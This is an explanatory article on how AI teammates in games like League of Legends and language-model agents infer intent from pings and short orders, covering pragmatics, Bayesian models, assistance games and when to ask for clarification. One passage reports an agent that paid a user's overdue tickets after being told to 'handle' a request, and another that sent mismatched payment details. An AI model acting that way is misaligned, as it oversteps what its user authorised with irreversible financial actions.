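# How AI teammates infer human intent from sparse, low-bandwidth signals

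## What a short signal says and what it leaves out

People who act together under time pressure often direct one another with low-bandwidth signals, which carry little information by themselves. Examples include a marker on a shared map, a two-word call, and a one-line order. The receiver works out the rest from the situation, from habit, and from what both sides already know. AI teammates in video games now take such orders from human players, and language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as file editors or payment systems, act on instructions of a sentence or less. Guessing the sender's wishes well saves everyone time, but a bad guess may lead the AI to do something nobody wanted, and if it can send money or delete files, the mistake may be irreversible.

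### Team games and their signals

Team video games are convenient for studying this problem because strangers have to coordinate within seconds through channels built by the game's designers. Researchers often use multiplayer online battle arenas (MOBAs), such as Riot Games' League of Legends and Tencent's Honor of Kings. In both games, two teams of five compete on one map, and each player controls a single character. In League of Legends, the teams try to destroy each other's base, and a match generally lasts 25 to 40 minutes. Teammates are mostly far apart for the first part of a match, so each player sees things that the other four do not.

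Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Less Talk, More Trust*, watched 22 League of Legends players during ranked matches and asked them about messages as they sent or ignored them. The players could communicate through typed chat, votes, "emotes" (small pictures that express a mood) and pings. A ping marks a spot on the map or an object and plays a sound to alert teammates. A plain ping does only that, while others also carry a label, which the player picks from a wheel around the cursor. *How to Ping in LoL*, a 2026 player guide from LoL Theory, lists eight labels. "All-In", "Push" and "Retreat" are instructions to teammates, "Assist Me" is a request for help, and "On My Way" is used to announce where the sender is going. "Enemy Vision", "Need Vision" and "Enemy Missing" concern what each side can see of the map.

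When a team can talk, one player may also make a shot-call, a short spoken decision about what the team should do next. Players of competitive shooters rely heavily on callouts, brief phrases in a shared code, and a wrong or missing callout can lose them the play. In the horror game Dead by Daylight, which has no explicit channel for such messages, players made up their own codes. According to Lee and colleagues' review of earlier research, these codes could be read in several ways and left players frustrated.

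### One ping on the dragon

A plain ping produces the same marker and sound whatever the sender means by it. Suppose a player puts one on the dragon, a monster that belongs to neither team and gives a bonus to the team that kills it. The sender may mean "attack it now", because the opponents are busy at the far end of the map, or "watch it", because the opponents could attack it at any moment. The sender may also mean "keep away", because three opponents have just slipped into the bushes beside it.

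The four teammates have the place. They have to supply the rest:

- Who should act. All four, or only the two who are close? The others may have better things to do.
- What to do there. Attack, watch and keep away are the obvious candidates, but a teammate could also go and block the path that leads to the dragon.
- For how long. A player who waits at the dragon for a minute gives up a minute of everything else.
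- Until when. The job may end with the dragon's death, or with the first sight of an opponent, whichever comes sooner.
- Within what limits. Is the dragon worth dying for? Is it worth a powerful ability that takes minutes to recharge, or a tower that nobody is left to defend?

A fuller command closes some of these gaps. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, split the order "Come And Kill The Dragon" into where to go (the dragon's location), what to do (attack it) and how long to continue (until it is dead). In records of human play, they found that 20 seconds is usually enough for players to complete about 80% of such moves. The plain ping supplies only the first of the three parts. Even the full command doesn't specify who should come or set a limit on what the team may sacrifice. In Gao and colleagues' example,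 the dragon is the better job for two humans and one AI player, while another human and another AI player do more good by clearing the top of the map.

In information theory, picking one of *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits. Gao and colleagues divide the map into 144 cells, the grid on which their AI teammates receive commands, so a ping on that map carries at most log₂ 144, or about 7.2, bits on average. The actual figure is lower because players ping a few important places far more often than the rest, and a predictable ping carries less information. All of this information is about the location and does not specify what to do there.

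Choosing among the three readings of the dragon ping takes another 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), if we assume for simplicity that they are equally likely. Choosing which of the four teammates should go takes 4 more, because there are 2⁴ = 16 possible groups, counting the empty one. So the receivers lack about 5.6 bits, not counting any information about duration or limits. A label from the eight-way wheel, chosen with one short drag of the mouse, adds at most 3 bits (log₂ 8). The label "All-In" would settle the action but not who should join or when to give up. The receivers have to infer the rest from who sent the marker, when they sent it, and the state of the game.

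### Literal content, convention and common ground

The literal content of a signal is its fixed meaning, without any inference about why the sender used it. The plain ping literally means little more than "look here". "On My Way" literally means that the sender is heading to the marked spot.

A convention is a shared rule for reading a signal beyond its literal content. Riot Games' */dev* post on the results of its 2023 preseason changes gives the example of an "On My Way" ping on an enemy character, which means "all-in", an order to commit everything to the kill. A veteran might know this, but a newer player does not. Riot added an "All-In" label that season because it wanted players to be able to express such basic ideas openly with the ping wheel, without relying on a decade of habit. Conventions can also contradict a signal's literal content. Lee and colleagues saw players put "Enemy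 Missing" pings on their own teammates to draw attention to a bad play. One participant ignored a vote to surrender, believing that the teammate who called it was only showing anger.

The sender and receiver must both know the convention, and each must be able to count on the other knowing it. This knowledge is part of their common ground, which is what they both know and know that they share. The philosopher Paul Grice introduced the term into the study of language use in lectures in 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe common ground as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions, and argue that two people cannot begin to coordinate on content without a vast amount of it.

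The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Ken and Maggy, who each believe that they are meeting at noon. The belief is mutual only if each also thinks the other holds it. Likewise, if two teammates have both just watched three opponents die, and each knows that the other saw it, a ping on the dragon almost certainly means "attack". If only the sender saw the deaths, the sender has good reason to ping, but the receiver has no way to infer that reason.

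Whether a signal is clear enough depends on its context as well as its wording. An instruction is underspecified if, with the available context, it fits more than one course of action. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes this from ambiguity, which is a property of the language itself. The one-letter call "b" is ambiguous. The glossary of the gaming company Mobalytics gives "retreat" as one meaning, and players also use the letter for a recall to base. Yet in the middle of a losing fight, "b" may leave no doubt about what to do. "Handle this request" contains no puzzling word, but it is underspecified if nothing in the context shows how the user wants it handled. The dragon ping can be well specified at one moment and underspecified half a minute later, when the opponents have come back to life.

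### Layers of intent and ways to miss them

A sender's intent has three layers: the next action, the goal behind it, and the limits on how the receiver may pursue that goal. With the dragon, the next action might be to walk over and attack. The goal might be to win the bonus, to keep the opponents from getting it, or to lure them away from a tower that the sender is about to attack. These goals call for the same first step but different later ones. If the opponents arrive in force, a player who wants the bonus may have to give up, while a player who only wanted to lure them away has already succeeded. A receiver who knows the action but not the goal can't tell which of these has happened.

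The limits are the layer a sender is least likely to spell out. "Take the dragon, but not if we'd lose three players" is far too long for a ping, and experienced players would find it odd to say at all. The sender assumes the receiver will find the limit obvious, which is reasonable between people who have played the same game for years, but somebody has to check that assumption when the receiver is a machine.

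Receivers go wrong in three ways that recur in very different settings:

- Wrong referent: the receiver takes the signal to point at something else. The sender pings an opponent who is standing beside the dragon, and a teammate attacks the dragon.
- Over-interpretation: the receiver takes the signal to mean or to permit more than the sender meant. A user tells an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays the user's overdue tickets.
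- Under-interpretation: the receiver takes the signal too literally and misses what the sender meant by it. A newcomer reads "On My Way" on an enemy as news about the sender's route and leaves the veteran to fight alone.

The ticket case comes from She and colleagues, who say the agent should have presented the pending requests and asked what to do with them. Instead it resorted to gap-filling, which means assuming the missing part when it could have looked or asked. They also describe an agent that picks the right payment tool but gives it details that do not match the request. If the mistaken detail is the payee, this is a wrong-referent error that could send money to the wrong recipient.

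Behaviour alone does not show whether an error has occurred, or which one. A teammate who charges at the dragon has understood the ping if it meant "attack", but has over-interpreted it if it meant "watch" or "keep away". A teammate who glances at the dragon and carries on has under-interpreted "attack", but may have responded correctly to "watch". A receiver who reads more into every signal will miss fewer hidden orders but carry out more orders that nobody gave, so a test that counts only one type of error will reward a partner for making more of the other.

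### Why teams accept the risk

The most obvious reason to send a short signal is that typing takes time. Riot Games' *Pings in Wild Rift*, a help page for the mobile version of League of Legends, gives the example of a player typing a warning about opponents in a bush. By the time the player finishes, the team has probably walked into the ambush. Lee and colleagues several times saw participants start typing, stop to react to something on the screen, and never send the message. Some players did stop to type when a point seemed too important for teammates to miss or misread, even though it delayed their own play.

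Riot Games has tried to make the signals more exact. Its *Preseason 2023* preview, from October 2022, announced that the main wheel would go from four labelled pings to eight. It also introduced a vote that opens when someone pings an objective such as the dragon, so that teammates can choose whether to take it or give it up, which the ping alone leaves open. Until then players had answered with "On My Way" or "Retreat", which the company thought could get "very confusing". In the matches that Lee and colleagues observed, there were tens of these votes, but none drew more than three responses, and often only the player who started the vote responded. Some participants said that the situation had changed before the team could finish voting. Riot Games' own review of the season found complaints that a vote did not make clear what the team wanted to do.

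Players can also miss signals. Nine of the 22 participants said they had not noticed a vote or chat message among everything else on the screen, and five said teammates tend to miss, ignore or misread pings. After the wheel gained more pings, some players were frustrated because they kept sending the wrong one by accident. Two of the four labels added in that preseason, "Hold" and "Bait", are missing from the 2026 list, and Lee and colleagues report that "Bait" was removed because players used it to abuse one another.

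Clark and Brennan offer a more general explanation, which they call the principle of least collaborative effort. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Grounding in communication*, people try to keep down the total effort they spend together on reaching mutual understanding, not just the speaker's share. A ping takes its sender almost no effort and leaves the work to the receiver. This helps the team as long as the receiver can do that work quickly from common ground. If the receiver lacks that common ground, both teammates may later have to spend far more effort than the sender saved.

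Finally, some designers keep channels narrow on purpose. League of Legends went 17 years without voice chat for the whole team, according to Engadget's *Riot, after 17 years, finally adds team voice chat*; the built-in voice channel worked only for groups that had joined a match together. Riot Games knew that strangers might coordinate better by voice, but held back because voice would bring new kinds of abuse, especially against women and people of color, whom other players target merely for speaking. In a March 2026 */dev* post on team voice, Riot attributed the long wait to safety and reliability and said that better technology for identifying bad actors had changed its mind.

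Riot Games scheduled voice chat for League of Legends for a game update in September 2026, but Washenko (2026), in *Riot is pulling voice chat from League of Legends 26.20*, reported that the company had withdrawn it. On November 17, Kicevski (2026), in *League of Legends Patch 26.23 Will Bring Back the Winter Map*, reported that a test would begin shortly in North America and Oceania. Players have to hold down a key to talk, and those with a poor conduct rating or a voice penalty can listen but not speak. Riot Games says text chat and pings will stay for years to come.

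## Theories of reading intent from a signal, and of when to ask

A player who sees a ping on the dragon has to infer why the sender pinged it. Psychologists and computer scientists treat this as a problem of probability. The receiver considers what the sender might want, then weighs how likely each aim was to produce the signal and how plausible that aim was beforehand. The result depends heavily on what the receiver assumes about the sender, and researchers disagree about which assumption is safe.

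### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Teammates often guess each other's goals without any signal at all. If a player leaves a fight and walks towards the dragon, the others can guess where that player is going. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, explain such guesses by turning planning around. A planner starts with a goal and looks for actions that reach it efficiently. In inverse planning, an observer starts with the actions and looks for a goal that would make them sensible. The calculation is Bayes' rule:

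P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term, the prior, is the probability of the goal before the observer has seen anything. The term before it, the likelihood, is the probability of these actions if the person had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for every possible goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The likelihood requires a theory of how people plan. Baker and colleagues assume that every step before the walker arrives carries a penalty, so a sensible walker takes a short route. To allow for mistakes, they assume the walker chooses each step with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is higher when the rest of the journey carries a smaller total penalty. A detour is strong evidence against a goal when β is high, because the walker then nearly always takes the best step, but it may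 be no evidence at all when β is low.

To test the model, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people a dot moving through simple mazes with three marked destinations, A, B and C. The animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each destination was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap that offered a shortcut to B. When the dot went around such a wall, people rated B less likely than when the wall was solid, because the dot had passed up the shortcut.

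The best version of the model let the dot change its goal now and then. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings, but a simple rule, that the dot's goal is whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path before judging what the dot's goal had been earlier, and the correlations were 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the rule. The rule mostly failed where the latest steps fitted two destinations equally well and only the earlier path could separate them. A machine teammate might therefore need only the simple rule much of the time, though assistive machines that guess a goal from a joystick often use the fuller inference.

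Baker and colleagues assume that the walker in the maze can see everything, so the observer doesn't need to work out what the walker believes. That assumption doesn't hold in a team game such as League of Legends, where a player may walk towards an ambush because they can't see the opponents.

### Signals that the sender wants others to understand

A player who pings is trying to communicate, unlike the dot in the maze, and this gives the receiver more evidence to interpret. Paul Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to cooperate, which includes saying as much as the situation calls for. If a speaker could easily have said something more specific but did not, the listener can often conclude that the speaker did not mean the more specific thing.

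The philosopher David Lewis studied signalling games in his 1969 book *Convention*. In the simplest kind, a sender knows the state of the world and chooses a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action. Both win if the action suits the state. Many codes would work equally well. One lantern can mean "by land" and two "by sea", or the reverse, as long as both players use the same code. The game explains why conventions are useful, but not how two strangers would settle on the same one.

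The Rational Speech Acts model, or RSA, turns Grice's idea into arithmetic. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, describe it as a formal version of Gricean pragmatics. *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) explains that listeners reason about how speakers choose their words, while speakers reason about how listeners will interpret them. The basic model stops this back-and-forth after three layers:

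- A literal listener knows only the fixed meaning of a signal and considers everything that it fits.
- A speaker chooses among signals according to how well each would inform the literal listener.
- A pragmatic listener works back from the signal to what such a speaker probably meant.

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, gave the model its original form. Their pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule:

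P(meaning | signal) = P(signal | meaning) × P(meaning) / (the sum of this product over all meanings)

Their speaker prefers specific words. If |w| is the number of objects that word w fits, then the probability of choosing w for an object is

P(w | object) = (1/|w|) / (the sum of 1/|w′| over all words w′ that fit the object)

Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". A speaker who meant the blue square could have said "blue" or "square". Each word fits two objects, so the speaker would say "blue" half of the time. A speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "blue" or "circle". "Blue" fits two objects and has a weight of 1/2, while "circle" fits only one and has a weight of 1, so the speaker would say "blue" 1/3 of the time. If the listener started with equal priors, the blue square now has a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 +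 1/3) = 3/5, and the blue circle has 2/5.

Frank and Goodman tested each part of this calculation separately. Their *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* list 745 online participants, of whom 206 bet on which word a speaker would use. Another 276 bet on which object a speaker meant by a word the participants did not know, which measured the prior. The other 263 saw the actual word and bet on the object. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the bets on words and 0.99 with the bets on objects. Some predictions were easy, since nobody would bet on a green square after hearing "blue". Without predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation with the bets on objects was lower but still 0.87.

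### The dragon ping, step by step

The same steps work for the ping on the dragon. Suppose the sender wants the team to attack it, watch it or keep away from it, and that all three are equally likely before any signal is sent. The sender can use a plain ping, which fits all three readings, or a danger ping, which fits only "keep away".

A literal listener who sees the plain ping gives each reading a probability of 1/3. After a danger ping, the same listener would be certain that the sender meant "keep away".

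A sender who means "attack" or "watch" can only use the plain ping. A sender who means "keep away" can use the plain ping or the danger ping, and chooses each in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would interpret it correctly. That probability is 1/3 for the plain ping and 1 for the danger ping, so this sender uses the plain ping (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4 of the time.

The pragmatic listener combines these figures with the equal priors. The weights are 1, 1 and 1/4, and dividing each by their sum of 9/4 gives the last column:

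| What the sender means | Literal listener's probability | How often the sender uses the plain ping | Pragmatic listener's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1/3 | 1 | 4/9 |
| Watch | 1/3 | 1 | 4/9 |
| Keep away | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/9 |

The absence of a danger ping makes "keep away" much less likely, because a sender who meant that would probably have used one. But the receiver can't use the same calculation to tell "attack" from "watch", since the sender had no better signal for either.

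Common ground can separate the three readings by changing the prior. If both players have just watched three opponents die, "attack" might start at 80% and the other two readings at 10% each. The plain ping then raises "attack" to about 86%, so most of that confidence comes from the situation.

### Machines that have to learn what a person wants

RSA describes how a listener should interpret a message, but an AI teammate also has to act on it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) puts interpretation and action into one framework, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on the human's goal, θ (theta). The human knows θ, but the robot knows only how likely each possible θ is.

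Formally, the game consists of a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. It also has a set of possible goals θ, a reward function that depends on θ, starting probabilities for the state and θ, and a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. The robot learns to serve the human's desires without adopting them. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring that person coffee rather than want coffee itself.

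Since the players share a reward, the human gains from teaching and the robot from learning, although the rules require neither. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the human does this, a robot that assumes the human is working alone can conclude only that θ is above 0.5. If all values were equally likely beforehand, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one item of each kind, the first round is worth 0.04 less, but the robot concludes that the human has no preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human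 does better overall by making the slightly worse choice in the first round, because the robot uses that choice to decide what to make.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its probabilities for θ. Even so, the best strategies are hard to compute. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), a few earlier studies used small grid worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰.

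A more serious difficulty for strangers in a team game is settling on the same pair of strategies when several pairs are equally good. The optimal strategies are the best that the human and the robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned the goal, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the problem of choosing among them for later work. This is the same problem as in Lewis's lantern example. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both sides to learn nearly optimal strategies over many rounds, but players who have just met may need to understand the first ping.

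### Codes that people invent on the spot

People can sometimes find a shared code without any practice. Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016), in *Instantaneous Conventions*, studied this with a computer game in which a sender and a receiver look at three boxes from opposite sides. Each box holds either a banana, which the players want, or a scorpion, which they want to avoid. Only the sender can see inside the boxes, and only the receiver can open them, using one axe per box. The sender communicates by placing one or two identical tokens on the boxes. Shadows show how many bananas there are, but in some rounds a wall hides the shadows from the receiver.

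Suppose that three boxes hold two bananas and one scorpion, and that the pair has two axes for opening boxes but only one token for marking them. If the token follows the obvious code and marks a banana, the receiver finds that banana but has to guess which of the other two boxes holds the second. Marking the scorpion is better, as long as the receiver understands the token as "not this one" and opens the other two boxes.

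In the first experiment, 22 students played 64 rounds, with a new random partner in each. Misyak and colleagues then ran a stricter version with 16 senders and 16 receivers, who took part on different days and never learned whether they had succeeded. The table shows how often senders put a token only on the scorpion when there were two bananas:

| Situation | First experiment | Second experiment |
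|---|---|---|
| Two tokens, two axes | 2% | 0% |
| One token, two axes | 91% | 56% |
| One token, two axes, wall hides the shadows | 48% | 23% |
| One token, one axe | 32% | 38% |

The same token switched from meaning "open this" to "leave this alone" and back as the situation changed. In the first experiment, this reversed code was the most common choice the first time it was useful, so the players hadn't needed to learn it by trial and error. A simple association between tokens and bananas cannot explain these results.

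Misyak and colleagues call the process joint inference. Both players consider what they can both see and do, and settle on the code that makes the most sense for the pair. Elsewhere, Misyak and Chater describe a broader version of the idea, called virtual bargaining, in which people work out what they would have agreed on if they'd had time to talk, then act as if they had. In the banana game, a sender and a receiver with a minute to talk would surely have agreed to mark the scorpion.

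A ping's meaning could change in the same way. If nobody is near the dragon, a ping on it may well mean "attack". If four teammates are already attacking it, they would learn nothing from a ping that meant "attack", so they might reasonably take it as a warning. An AI with a fixed table of meanings would miss this change.

People also fell short of the theory in both experiments. In the first, when the wall hid the shadows, the receiver could not know that there were two bananas, yet nearly half of the senders' choices still relied on the reversed code. These senders apparently didn't allow for what their partners couldn't see. In the second, when there were two bananas, one token and two axes, receivers opened both unmarked boxes in only 45% of rounds, and about 28% of participants never used the reversed code in this situation.

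### Whether to act, ask or do nothing

A receiver may draw every reasonable conclusion from a signal and still be unsure what the sender wants. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out what a computer should do in that case, using a Microsoft system called LookOut as his example. LookOut read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask the user, or do nothing.

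Horvitz chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, then

expected utility of acting = *p* × (utility if wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (utility if unwanted)

Acting is better than doing nothing when the probability that the user wants the action is above a threshold, *p*\*, at which the two options have equal expected value. If *B* is the user's gain from a wanted action and *C* is the harm from an unwanted one, both compared with doing nothing, the threshold is *C* / (*B* + *C*). An action that would do nine times as much harm if unwanted as good if wanted therefore needs a probability above 90%.

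Asking usually does less harm than taking an unwanted action, but it is less convenient for the user than a wanted action taken without asking. When both are true, the system should do nothing if the probability that the user wants the action is low, ask if it is intermediate, and act if it is high. Horvitz notes that the two thresholds separating these responses move with the situation. If the user is rushed, failing to help does more harm, so the system should act at a lower probability. If the user is deep in another task, an unwanted interruption does more harm, so the threshold for acting rises.

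For the dragon, suppose that attacking pays 9 if the sender meant "attack", 0 if the sender meant "watch", and −27 if the sender meant "keep away". Doing nothing pays 0. With the pragmatic listener's probabilities, the expected value of attacking is

(4/9 × 9) + (4/9 × 0) + (1/9 × −27) = 4 + 0 − 3 = +1

Attacking is therefore better than doing nothing. Now suppose the receiver can ask, which lowers the payoff by 2, and always gets a clear answer in time. The receiver would attack after hearing "attack" and do nothing otherwise. The expected value is (4/9 × 9) − 2 = +2, which is better still.

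Asking would be worth 4 if it carried no penalty. That is 3 more than attacking at once, so asking is the best choice as long as the penalty is less than 3. Decision theorists call this difference the expected value of perfect information. It also equals the expected regret of attacking, which is how much worse a receiver who attacks does, on average, than one who knows what the sender meant. Here, attacking has a 1/9 chance of leaving the receiver 27 worse off than doing nothing, which again gives 3. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people follow a similar logic, asking for clarification when their best option risks a large loss compared with what they could achieve with full information.

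Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to language-model agents. Their method weighs the expected benefit of a question against the effort it demands of the user, so nobody has to adjust a confidence threshold for each task. With a threshold, the right confidence level for asking would depend on what is at stake. If the penalty for attacking at the wrong time were −9 instead of −27, the probabilities would be the same, but the value of an answer would fall from 3 to 1, which is less than the 2 subtracted for asking.

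In a team fight, the answer may not arrive in time, as with the League of Legends votes that few players answered. Suppose the receiver attacks anyway if no answer comes. Asking then always subtracts 2 but adds 3 only if an answer comes in time, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a timely answer is above 2/3. The receiver may also have options besides these three. Horvitz recommends that a system do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. LookOut, for example, opened a view of the whole week if it could not identify the day of a meeting. Similarly, a teammate could walk towards the dragon without attacking it. Another option is to look for missing information before asking, and tests of language-model agents check whether they do this.

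### When the sender is in a hurry

The value of +1 for attacking assumes a careful sender, who uses the danger ping three times out of four when the team should keep away. If the sender is instead in a hurry and uses the plain ping for everything, the plain ping is no evidence against "keep away", and each of the three readings goes back to a probability of 1/3. Attacking is then worth (9 + 0 − 27) / 3 = −6, but a receiver who still assumes a careful sender believes it is worth +1.

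| The receiver's choice | True value with a careful sender | True value with a hurried sender |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | +1 | −6 |
| Ask first, at a cost of 2 | +2 | +1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The receiver calculates correctly, but from a wrong model of the sender, so a bad action looks good. If the receiver can't tell careful senders from hurried ones, attacking has a negative expected value when more than one sender in nine is hurried. Asking is much safer, because the answer corrects the receiver's mistake about the sender.

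Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, turn this worry into a general objection. They distinguish a literal human, who just pursues the goal, from a pedagogic human, who chooses actions that will teach the robot what the goal is. A robot is literal or pedagogic according to which kind of human it assumes it is watching. For example, a robot that needs to know whether people may walk on the grass might see someone use the pavement. A pedagogic human would have crossed the grass if it was allowed, to show the robot that it was. A pedagogic robot therefore concludes that the grass is forbidden, when the person may just have preferred the pavement.

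Milli and Dragan prove that one kind of mismatch is never better than the other in any game where both players share the same payoff. From best to worst, with ties possible, the order is:

1. pedagogic robot, pedagogic human
2. literal robot, pedagogic human
3. literal robot, literal human
4. pedagogic robot, literal human

The proof compares neighbouring pairs in the ranking. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic human, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic human with a literal robot. The pedagogic human improves on the literal human's choices for a literal robot, so this second pair does at least as well as a literal human with a literal robot. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal human, so a literal human with a pedagogic robot comes last. The dragon example follows the same order if asking is impossible. A receiver who reads a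 lot into a plain ping scores +1 with a careful sender but −6 with a hurried one. A receiver who reads nothing into it does nothing and scores 0 with either sender.

Milli and Dragan also used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 online participants moved through a grid where some colours of tile could lose them points. In one condition, people only had to score well. In the other, they also earned a bonus if a learner watching them did well. The robot had to infer which colours were safe. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference was not statistically significant.

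One reason is that people differ. The literal model fit 89.7% of the non-teachers better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of the pedagogic robot's poor performance with real people, who must have departed from the model in other ways too.

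### Replies to the objection

Giving the robot a better model of people may not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan tried a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models, which predicted what people did much better than either model alone but didn't improve the robot's guesses about the tiles. They show that a model can be better at predicting behaviour from a goal but worse at inferring the goal from behaviour. In the dragon case, a model might predict very accurately where players stand and when they ping, yet be wrong about how often they use a plain ping to mean "keep away", which is what matters there.

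Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that literal reading also has dangers. In their example, a human and a robot build a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one. The first possible shape needs both new blocks at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Suppose the human wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted the first shape would certainly do this, while someone who wanted the second would do it half of the time. If the robot's prior for the first shape was *b*, its posterior is 2*b* / (1 + *b*). With a prior of 1/5, the posterior is only 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. If the human had started on top, the robot would have put its block at the side and built the same wrong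 shape. Whenever the prior is below 1/3, the human cannot correct the robot, however rationally the human acts.

A pragmatic robot avoids this problem. Someone who wants the second shape loses nothing by always starting on top, so a block placed at the side can signal the first shape. The robot can then identify either goal from a single move, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac conclude that a pragmatic robot gives people more control because it responds more strongly to what they do.

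This holds only if signaling takes the human no time or effort and the human is close to perfectly rational. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculated the robot's beliefs for simulated humans and did not test people. Picking a danger ping from a wheel takes at least a moment, and players are most likely to use the plain ping for everything when they are in the middle of a fight. A robot that responds strongly to deliberate signals will also respond strongly to accidental ones. The reply gives a good reason to worry about literal robots, especially those that start out confident and wrong, but it doesn't show that pragmatic reading is safe with a hurried teammate.

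Milli and Dragan suggest working on the human side as well, by building robots that are easier to teach. In a game, this could simply mean making the danger ping quicker to send. If it took no more effort than the plain ping, a receiver could more reasonably infer something from its absence.

### What theory alone cannot settle

The theories give the right answer only if their inputs are right, and most of those inputs must come from observation. Frank and Goodman had no formula for how likely people were to talk about each object, so they measured it. In LookOut, the utilities were default values that users could change. The dragon payoffs are invented, and a small change would reverse the decision. If the loss from a mistaken attack were 37 instead of 27, attacking would be slightly worse than doing nothing, even with a careful sender.

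The inference also depends on which meanings the receiver considers. A sender may ping the dragon to lure the opponents away from a tower, which isn't among the three readings. A receiver who follows Bayes' rule can never arrive at a meaning that started with a probability of zero, and may become very confident in a wrong one. Asking may not correct the misunderstanding if the receiver offers only "attack", "watch" and "keep away" as answers, because the sender may pick the nearest one.

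A close fit to human judgments also doesn't prove that people reason as the model does. In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, the simple rule about the last movement did almost as well as inverse planning. Frank and Goodman's correlations are for average bets, and an average can look orderly even if many individuals are inconsistent. An AI partner deals with individuals, so to rely on a missing danger ping, it needs an estimate of how often this sender would have used one in this kind of fight. That estimate can come only from records of real play. Fukushima and colleagues used such records from the card game Hanabi to test whether people's choices convey anything beyond the literal content of their hints.

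## Field studies of pings and shot-calls in team games

Team games leave unusually complete records of how people use short signals. A game server can log who pinged what and when, a replay shows what everyone did next, and every match ends with a result. Researchers have also interviewed players, watched them play and analysed their voice calls. They have learned a lot about what players send and how teammates feel about receiving it, but much less about whether teammates understand a particular ping or it helps them win.

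### How often players ping

The two most common labelled pings in League of Legends are "On My Way" and "Enemy Missing". According to statistics that Lee and colleagues quote, players send them an average of 0.267 and 0.164 times per minute, respectively. In a 30-minute match, each player therefore sends about 8 of the first and 5 of the second, and a team of five sends about 65 in total. Players ranked Master or above, near the top of the ladder, send 0.489 and 0.245 per minute, or about 110 per team in a match of the same length.

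Better players ping more, but that doesn't mean everyone should. In *Ping to Win?*, Leavitt, Keegan and Clark (2016) studied how the number of pings relates to performance in League of Legends. Lee and colleagues summarize the relationship as concave: pings allow quick and precise communication, but too many of them interrupt and distract. Their summary mistakenly places the research in Heroes of the Storm, another MOBA. Guo (2026) correctly names the game in *Understanding Emergent Non-Verbal Communication in the Delta Force Competitive Video Game*.

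In a simple model, the total benefit of a player's pings rises quickly at first, flattens out, and then falls as the player sends more. Suppose the player sends the most useful pings first, so the *n*th ping's value to the team, *v*(*n*), falls as *n* grows. Each ping, however useful, also distracts four teammates, with a loss of *c* for each. The *n*th ping then helps only if *v*(*n*) is greater than 4*c*, and the total benefit falls once the player starts sending pings whose value is below 4*c*.

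The same curve could appear even if pings had no effect on performance. In an invented example, newcomers send 5 pings per match and score 40 on a performance measure, simply because they are new. Experienced players send 15 and score 60. Players whose match is going badly send 40, mostly to complain, and score 30. Performance rises and then falls as pings increase, but nobody in this example would play better or worse by changing how often they ping. Lee and colleagues did see losing teams turn to arguments and venting near the end of a match, so some of the heaviest pinging may be a result of losing.

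### Just before and just after a ping

Ping totals for a whole match also don't show what each ping did. In Heroes of the Storm, players ping in distinct styles that affect team performance differently, so two players with the same total may be using pings in quite different ways.

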